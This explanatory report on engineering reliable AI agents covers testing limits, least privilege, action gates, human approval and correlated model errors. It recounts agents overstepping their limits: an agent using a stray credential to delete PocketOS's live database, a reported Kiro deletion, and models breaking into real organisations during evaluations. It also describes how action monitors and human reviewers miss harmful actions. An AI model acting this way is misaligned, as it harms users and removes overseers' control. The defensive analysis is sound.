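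Suppose the shop's order system returns an empty list instead of an error when it is overloaded. The agent would find no earlier refund on the order and might pay a second one. A better model might detect the problem, but it would be easier to make the order system report that the lookup had failed. Later checks can also help. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) found that designs in which agents work in loops with feedback neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse.

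Researchers chose the faults in all these experiments, so the results can show which designs are fragile but not how often the shop's order system will return an empty list.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the shop wants to show that its agent wrongly pays fewer than one refund in 10,000. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

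Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes about 47,000 in total, with no other failures. The agent issues 30,000 refunds in 30 hours, but someone has to decide whether each was correct. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 1,000 hours, and automatic checks of amounts and dates would remove only part of that work.

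The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running 300 test claims 100 times each produces 30,000 results, but they cover only 300 claims. Even if the agent passes every time, the shop can only conclude that it mishandles fewer than about 1% of claims like those. Fraudsters make this harder because they look for claims that the shop did not test. After a change of model or instructions, the shop may have to start counting again, and a trial release of the new version to a few customers would need just as many independent claims to support the same conclusion.

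### Targets that testing cannot reach

Safety engineers often need far lower failure rates. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded from this kind of problem that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. They found that reliability growth models, which predict future performance from the decline in failures during debugging, also need an excessive amount of testing.

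Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that one will work when another fails. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if just one in 1,000 of the first version's failures coincides with a failure of the second, both will fail together once in 100 million hours, which is 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot rule out such an overlap at these rates, because the joint failures are too rare to observe. Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability at City University in London, likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds.

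IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets for safety functions such as an emergency stop. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and stricter levels apply where failure would have worse consequences. For a function that is rarely needed, the target limits the chance of a dangerous failure each time something calls on it. For one in frequent or continuous use, the target is a rate per hour. The 3/n rule gives the amount of clean testing that would demonstrate each limit:

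| Level | Limit per demand | Clean demands | Limit per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Testing many copies at once shortens the calendar time, but most organisations still cannot demonstrate the stricter hourly targets this way. For software, the standard therefore relies heavily on how developers specify, design, review and test it. Nobody can yet inspect a large language model as these methods require. Strict targets make more sense for simple software around the model, such as the check that blocks refunds above $200, because an engineer can verify its logic completely.

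### Counting failures in the field

Records of actual use avoid the need to guess what real conditions will be like. But a count of failures means little without its exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements in tests of driverless cars on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019, using miles driven as the exposure. A disengagement is an event in which a car leaves autonomous mode, and it need not involve a crash.

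| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate | Clear trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | No |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove much further. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, but its rate was seven times Waymo's.

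The last column depends on how the events cluster. The Poisson model, a standard statistical model for counts, assumes that events occur independently at a given rate, so the variance of a count equals its average. But real events often come in bunches, and ten disengagements at the same roadworks provide less evidence about a car's general performance than ten on different roads. The variance was about twice what the model assumes for Waymo and about three times for Pony AI, so the analysts widened their margins of error by the square root of these ratios. Waymo's slight improvement had looked weakly supported before the adjustment, but afterwards the analysts could not distinguish it from no change.

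The adjustment accounts for clustering but does not explain it. Changes in routes or in the fleet might have caused it, and monthly totals hide differences between individual cars. Disengagement counts also leave out dangerous driving in which nobody took over, so a falling rate does not prove that the cars became safer.

Pan and colleagues argue that the same methods would work for agents, with tool calls or hours of work in place of miles, but they know of no public repository with the necessary data. Collections of AI incidents describe what went wrong but don't record how much the systems were used, so failure rates can't be calculated from them.

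The shop can keep such records itself. Suppose its auditors check 10,000 refunds in a month and find 30 that broke the policy, a rate of 0.3%. If the errors were independent, the 95% range would be about 0.19% to 0.41%, well above the shop's target of 0.1%. If they cluster as strongly as Pony AI's disengagements, perhaps because a few customers sent many similar claims, the range widens to about 0.11% to 0.49%. The low end would then be only just above the target, and the shop would do well to look at those few customers' claims before attributing the errors to the model.

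## Limiting what one agent can damage

No practical test can show that the refund agent will never go badly wrong, so the shop also has to limit how much it loses if that happens. The blast radius of a fault is the most it can damage before something contains it. For an agent that repeats one kind of action, a simple product gives an upper limit:

*loss ≤ share of traffic affected × actions per hour × largest loss per action × (hours to detect + hours to stop)*

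Suppose a faulty update makes the agent pay every claim it receives, up to the cap of $200. If the update reaches all customers and staff need an hour to notice and stop it, the shop loses at most 1 × 1,000 × $200 × 1, or $200,000. If the shop first releases the update to 5% of customers (a canary release) and stops it within 12 minutes, it loses at most 0.05 × 1,000 × $200 × 0.2, or $2,000.

The shop can also limit its losses without detecting anything. If the payment service caps payouts at $50,000 an hour, the shop cannot lose more than that in an hour, even when nobody is watching. Ordinary refunds come to about $40,000 an hour, so the cap leaves some room for busy periods, but a much lower cap would block valid claims. The cap also doesn't prevent slow losses, such as the $1,200 an hour from wrongly paying 3% of claims.

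### When the formula fails

The formula gives a true limit only if something enforces each number in it. The rate of 1,000 refunds an hour is just how many claims customers happen to send, so a bug that makes the harness repeat payments could raise it to 20,000 and the maximum hourly loss to $4 million. The payment service must also enforce the $200 cap. If the cap appears only in the model's instructions, the largest loss per action is whatever the payment service will accept.

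Losses may continue after staff stop the agent. Payments may still be waiting in a queue, or a thief may have copied the agent's credentials, the digital keys that give it access to other systems.

The formula doesn't help with a single irreversible act of unlimited value. If an agent can publish the customer database, doing it once is enough to cause the harm, and a faster alarm would come too late. The shop has to make sure the agent has no way to perform such acts.

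### Limiting what the agent can reach

The first step is to give each agent its own identity. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Google uses AI to run its services, forbids agents to work with their developers' standing credentials. With a separate identity, other systems can refuse an agent something they would allow a person to do, and the logs show whether the agent or the person acted. Staff can also stop an agent faster, because they can cut off its access without locking out other agents. Standards for agent identity are at an early stage, and NIST, the US standards agency, is still collecting comments on its project *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

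An identity limits damage only if it comes with few permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, states that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. Its example is a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits all of the agent's access, and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

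The shop could give its agent a payment tool that can only refund an existing order to the original card, up to the amount the customer paid. An attacker who took complete control of the agent could then cause invalid refunds but could not transfer money to their own account.

Credentials should also expire quickly. The same guidance warns about checking an agent's permissions only when it starts, since an attacker can then keep using a permission that should have lapsed. A thief who copies a credential that works for ten minutes can take at most about $33,000 at the agent's normal rate, even if nobody notices the theft. Expiry does not protect against an agent that goes wrong, because the agent keeps receiving new credentials.

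Network isolation restricts which other computers the agent's machine can contact. The refund agent needs only the order database, the payment service and the company that runs its model, so the shop can block everything else. But the isolation may be incomplete without anyone knowing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

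The earliest of these incidents happened in April 2026, and Anthropic found them in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Only six runs had led to a break-in, so waiting for visible damage was a poor way to discover the open connection. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment would probably have revealed it before the first run.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every cybersecurity evaluation, and to have the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision. The shop should likewise test its barrier after each change to the network, because an engineer who opens a connection to fix a problem may forget to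 close it.

### Limiting how much it can do

An agent still needs limits on how much it can do within the systems it can reach. Google requires agent-specific rate limits and automatic cut-offs for runaway loops. The shop already has a cap of $50,000 an hour, but narrower limits are often more useful. The shop's policy lets a few fraudsters make endless claims, and a limit of $400 a month per customer would close that gap while affecting few honest customers. An attacker could also use up the hourly cap with false claims and leave nothing for anyone else, so when the shop reaches the cap, it should hold claims for staff instead of refusing them.

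A dry run calculates what an action would do without doing it. Google requires this feature in any system its agents operate. Suppose the shop recalls a faulty lamp and asks the agent to refund everyone who bought one. If the shop sold 120 lamps and the dry run lists 12,000 payments, the mistake is visible before any money moves. A dry run is useful only if a person or a program compares the result with a sensible figure and can block the action. The situation may also change between the dry run and the real action.

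An independent gate examines each proposed action and either blocks or allows it. The simplest gates apply fixed rules, such as the check on the purchase date. Rules are much harder to write for a coding agent, which can run almost any command. Whether it should delete a folder, for example, depends on what the user wanted.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate in which a second model judges the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The second model sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a wrong decision. A fast first pass flags any doubtful action, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions.

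This gate blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A gate like this makes damaging mistakes rarer, but it does not lower the upper limit in the formula because it could still miss the most damaging one.

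Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. An agent could split a $300 refund into two payments that each pass the $200 check. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor for such cases. It records which data went into each file, so it can detect when a harmless-looking report contains records that the user wanted to keep private. It blocks actions when evidence is missing. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when the team used it as a gate, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A simpler option for the shop is to have its gate add up all the refunds on an order.

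### Google's actuation layer and autonomy levels

Google combines several of these controls in one system. An agent called AI Operator investigates faults in Google's services and proposes repairs, such as moving traffic away from a failing group of servers. It has no direct access to the tools for making these repairs, so it sends a request to Actus, software that turns the request into a definite plan and checks it. Actus confirms that the plan responds to an open incident, that it doesn't conflict with another action in progress, and that a dry run gives an acceptable result. The checks for moving traffic also cover spare capacity and a global rate limit, and they apply equally to people and agents. After carrying out the plan, Actus checks whether the repair worked. It also lets staff pause all agents in an emergency.

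Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, which would also suit the refund agent:

| Level | Division of work at Google | In the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | People do everything | Staff read and pay claims |
| L1 | AI monitors and investigates, and a person approves and carries out the repair | The agent recommends a decision, and staff make the payment |
| L2 | AI also carries out the repair, once a person has approved it | The agent pays after staff approve |
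| L3 | AI approves and carries out repairs in specific, well-defined situations | The agent pays ordinary claims up to $200 by itself |
| L4 | AI handles a whole incident, including trying something else if a repair fails | The agent settles unusual disputes from start to finish |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. To move up a level, an agent has to perform well on past incidents for which human experts have confirmed the right response.

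However, if an agent asks to act at L3 while Actus detects a high risk or an abnormal state in the service, Actus automatically lowers the request to L2 and asks a person to approve it. The shop could do the same when hourly refunds pass $45,000 or the order database slows down. Its staff could not approve 1,000 claims an hour, so many customers would have to wait, but losses would grow no faster than staff approved claims.

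The design is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Google reports that AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents but does not report how many harmful actions Actus blocked or let through. The downgrade also sends the hardest decisions to people when they are busiest.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its founder was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the service meant for testing. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of what happened next.

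The agent found that its credentials didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a credential that allowed this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that credential to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also delete data. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the live database within nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

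The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct newer reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

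PocketOS did recover its data, as Crane announced in a message of 27 April reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that PocketOS got all its data back, that Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions by this route.

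Sources differ on the date of the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) shows a post by Crane, dated 25 April, that places the deletion "yesterday afternoon", or 24 April. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April, a Friday, as Crane's account requires. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the event under 27 April, perhaps because of when the press reported it.

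In terms of the formula, this was one action with an enormous largest loss. A rate limit would have allowed it, and nobody could have responded to an alarm within nine seconds. Crane's project rules and Cursor's own rules both told the agent not to run destructive commands without a request, but it ran one anyway.

Least privilege would have helped most, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether it was available. Crane writes that every Railway credential had full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower types existed, limited to one project or environment, but that Railway's steps for creating a credential didn't make it obvious which type to pick. Even the narrower types limit only where a credential works, not what it can do there. A credential made for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the site's database, so Crane's demand for credentials limited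 to particular operations seems justified.

Other controls might also have worked. A credential that expired within an hour would have been useless by the time the agent found it. Anthropic designed its gate for Claude Code to block agents that search for other credentials after a login error, because this had happened inside the company. A request for human approval would have been less dependable, because the command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not show that it held live data.

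### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, failed in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) dates the outage to the middle of the month and says it lasted about 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the incident, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

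Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The company also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

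The two accounts are compatible, since an agent may have chosen a destructive repair and a role with too many permissions may have let it succeed. If Amazon's explanation is right, least privilege would have reduced the largest loss a single action could cause. A gate that blocked the deletion of a live environment, whoever gave the command, would also have reduced it. Amazon instead emphasises a new requirement for peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, which depends on the reviewer noticing the problem. The share of traffic affected was already small because the fault stayed in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions.

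Amazon is right that a person could have misused the same role, but the agent's involvement is still relevant. Abdelwahab observes that people know the difference between a live system and a test copy even when the software treats them alike, whereas an agent may not. So permissions that caused no trouble for years when only people held them may be too broad for an agent.

### How well does human approval work?

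Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's important actions, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends this for high-impact or sensitive ones. The danger is that people who see one harmless request after another stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

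Three experiments measured how many bad actions reviewers stop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, using displays with different amounts of information. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day.

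| Experiment | Bad actions among those reviewed | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in a long session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, brief request | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, request with history and combined effect | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. The bad actions in Yan's experiment included $12 travel insurance that the user hadn't asked for, which some participants may have been happy to buy. Still, reviewers did worst where bad actions were rarest, and in real use they are usually rare. Anthropic's testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

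Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to replace most approval requests with its automated gate. Its testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own code. But the gap is very large, with the gate stopping 89% of the same commands and the testers 13.6%. The gate stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that the gate allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the gate missed, less than their overall rate, so the two tended to fail on the same commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

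Better displays may help reviewers, but they can slow decisions. Hossain and colleagues found that reviews improved when reviewers saw the user's original restriction, the agent's earlier steps and their combined effect, but the median decision time roughly doubled, from 16 to 33 seconds. Most of the improvement came from the added information. The benefit of organising the same facts around their combined effect was uncertain, because the margin of error included zero. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

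People also struggle to decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan had one group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action.

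Asking for human approval more often can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a gate that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer will be tired when the dangerous action arrives. An attacker could exploit this by wearing reviewers out on purpose, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates such attacks. At the refund desk, a fraudster might send hundreds of harmless claims before the false one.

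If staff spent 33 seconds on each of 1,000 refunds an hour, the shop would need nine people working without a break, and they would probably soon stop reading the claims. If fixed rules picked out the most suspicious 1%, such as a third claim from the same customer in a month, one person could review each hour's ten claims in under six minutes. People may also pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The shop could therefore have a manager approve the plan for a product recall, including the number of payments and their total, and have the payment service enforce those figures.

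## Keeping one failure from spreading to every copy

A large service runs many copies of its agent at once, so a fault that reaches all of them multiplies the loss. The blast radius formula includes this effect as the share of traffic affected. Engineers reduce that share by dividing a service into parts that fail separately. This works well against crashes and overload, but much less well when every part depends on the same AI model.

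### Bulkheads, cells and shuffle sharding

Shipbuilders fit watertight walls called bulkheads so that one leak doesn't flood the whole hull. In software, a bulkhead gives each kind of work its own pool of resources. If the shop's refund agent and its product search share 100 connections to the order database, a surge of searches can take all 100 and stop refunds. If each has its own 50 connections, the surge stops only searches.

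A cell goes further because it is a self-contained copy of the service, with its own harness, queue and storage, that handles only some of the customers. Suppose the shop splits its customers evenly among eight cells, and a bad configuration file makes the agent in one of them pay every claim at the $200 cap. That cell handles 125 refunds an hour, so the shop loses at most $25,000 an hour instead of $200,000.

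Amazon's cloud division uses a refinement called shuffle sharding, which AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains with an example of eight workers, which could be servers or queues. Suppose a request crashes any worker that handles it. If all eight workers serve every customer, the remaining workers take over the request after each crash until none are left. Without this refinement, dividing the workers into four fixed pairs limits the damage to a quarter of the customers.

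Shuffle sharding instead gives each customer one of the 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs of workers. If one customer breaks both of its workers, about 1 in 28 of the others have the same pair and lose service completely. Another 12 in 28 share one worker, and 15 in 28 share none. Customers who share one worker keep their service only if their software tries their other worker and that worker has spare capacity. For the shop, trying again also risks paying twice.

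The number of possible server combinations grows quickly as servers are added. Amazon's Route 53, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of servers, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain. That allows about 730 billion combinations, enough for AWS to ensure that no two customers' domains share more than two servers. When attackers flood one domain with traffic, every other domain still has at least two working servers.

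### When every cell runs the same model

A worker that crashes harms only the customers assigned to it, but a request that fools one copy of a model can fool every copy. Suppose a fraudster discovers that the shop's agent always pays claims that include a forged courier notice. The same notice works in all eight cells because they run the same model with the same instructions. The fraudster can reach every cell by opening enough accounts, or post the trick online for others to use.

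A model update can also reach every cell at once. If the supplier replaces the model behind a name that all eight cells use, the maximum hourly loss goes back to $200,000. When a supplier offers fixed versions, the shop can avoid this by moving one cell at a time to the new version, though that doesn't help with a weakness the model has had from the start.

These are common-cause failures, in which supposedly separate components fail for the same reason. They also weaken the other popular use of multiple copies, which is having them check each other.

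### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model estimates how much shared causes of failure reduce the value of redundancy. It divides each component's failures into two kinds, those that happen independently and those that affect all the components at once. The fraction of the second kind is β (beta).

Suppose the shop has three models vote on whether to pay each claim, and each model errs on 5% of claims. If they err independently, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

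*3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%*

If half of the three models' errors are shared, all three err together on 2.5% of claims. On the rest, each errs independently 2.5% of the time, which gives a wrong majority in 3 × 0.025² × 0.975 + 0.025³, or about 0.2%, of cases. The total is about 2.7%, so in an hour with 1,000 claims the majority vote would be wrong about 27 times, compared with 7 if all errors were independent and 50 with one model alone.

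Adding voters barely helps once some errors are shared:

| Share of errors in common (β) | Wrong majority, three voters | Wrong majority, nine voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The model is crude, because a real shared cause might affect two voters but not the third. The model also doesn't give the value of β for a particular set of components, so engineers have to measure it.

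### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1980s, some software engineers hoped for a very low β from N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

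After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs.

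Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Students thousands of miles apart made overlapping mistakes, probably because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

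Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, that the problem was too small to allow real diversity, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

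In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Their best evidence is a repeat of the experiment led by David Eckhardt of NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It also found that failures were not independent, using 20 programs and a development process close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part.

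Knight and Leveson appear to have been right on the narrow question of independence, but they never concluded that voting was useless, and their own figures show that it helped. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a majority of three failed on about 40, so voting made the system about 17 times as reliable. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have been wrong on only about one input per million, an improvement of several hundred times.

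Writing many versions of a program used to be expensive, which limited interest in N-version programming. Language models have made it cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again.

### How often language models fail together

Different language models may make the same mistakes, since many learn from similar text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, because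 good models would then give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and 100 people had labelled each pair. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges provide roughly as much information as

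*k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)*

independent ones. The measured φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence predicts fewer than one. Even when they all agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Kohli used two further sets of language questions, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tried a similar vote with 15 models on legal questions:

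| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, third set | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison slightly favors the single model because researchers identified the best one after seeing the results. Still, an operator who has tested several models will usually get better results by running the best one than by letting weaker models outvote it.

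Every model in a large group can fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Any system that selects one of the models' answers must fail on those problems too. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so measuring pairs underestimates how often all the models fail. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

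Those experiments used questions with fixed answers. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of agents on retail and financial tasks, including the application of refund policies. One agent passed its work to a second, and ordinary software checked whether each had followed its rules. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, and the team varied the second over 18,000 tasks:

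| Second agent's model | Second agent's failures | Both failed, when either did |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 37% | 90% |
| A smaller model from the same company | 51% | 74% |
| Another company's model | 37% | 79% |

When both agents used the same model, they both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with 14.6% if their failures had been independent. The first agent's bad work might have caused some of the second's failures, but the overlap was also large when the agents never saw each other's output. If β were near 90% for the shop's three voters, they would be wrong on 4.5% of claims, hardly better than one model at 5%.

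Using a different model reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company had no consistent additional effect. The 74% for the smaller model is misleadingly low because that model made many extra mistakes of its own. These were fairly small models that failed often, so the exact percentages may not apply to the strongest models.

### Limits that disappear along a chain of agents

Copies can also share a mistake because one agent gives the others their instructions. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 600 harmless office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions, such as sending a letter the agents were only supposed to draft. They compared a single agent, groups of equal agents, and hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work and pass it down.

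On average across five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, hierarchies with one level of supervisors in 2.7%, and hierarchies with three levels in 19.8%. Groups of equal agents did so in less than 1%, even when they had as many agents carrying out tasks as the largest hierarchy. The deeper hierarchies also finished more of the work, so an operator who measured only completion would have preferred them. The experiment can't separate the effect of depth from the effects of handoffs and tool calls, which increased with depth.

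When the restriction got lost, it was usually at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. At the shop, a supervisor told to "prepare refunds for the recalled lamps, but pay nothing until the manager approves" might tell its workers to "process the lamp refunds". Every worker would then have the same faulty instruction.

Whether the workers act on such an instruction depends on the model. Hierarchies made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol often lost the restriction but took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led and GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, the figure was 24.9%. This combination is tempting because Nano is cheaper, but testing Sol alone would not have revealed the problem.

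Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. One checked each proposed action against the user's original request, which a separate program kept outside the chain. This check reduced reserved actions with every model and changed completion by at most 4.5 percentage points. The other passed a list of permissions down the chain, which each agent could narrow but not widen. This stopped every reserved action, but supervisors removed permissions that workers needed, and completion fell by as much as 36 points. The shop should therefore have its payment service look up the manager's approval directly, whatever the supervisor has told the workers.

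### When the model provider fails

If eight cells all call one company's model, they all stop working when that model becomes unavailable. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API returned errors for much of the day. OpenAI traced the problem to a routine operating system update that went to many separate servers and disconnected them from the network.

A second provider can share a hidden dependency with the first. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, distributed an oversized configuration file across its network, and the software that handled the traffic failed. Many users lost access to both ChatGPT and Claude. A business that reached its main and backup models through Cloudflare could have lost both at once, so the shop needs to check which services its two providers both depend on.

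Even when the backup model works, the agent may behave differently because the new model may interpret the same harness, instructions and tools differently. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one agent's model with a smaller one, its failure rate rose from 37% to 51%. In the three-level hierarchies that Xu and colleagues tested, the share of tasks with reserved actions ranged from 1.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 33.5% with Qwen3.7 Plus. An availability dashboard would show a successful switch despite differences like these.

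Pan and colleagues require new tests after certain changes, including a change of model, and nobody can run those tests during an outage. The shop would have to test the backup beforehand and repeat the tests whenever it changes the instructions. It could also send the backup a few real claims every day to keep its record current.

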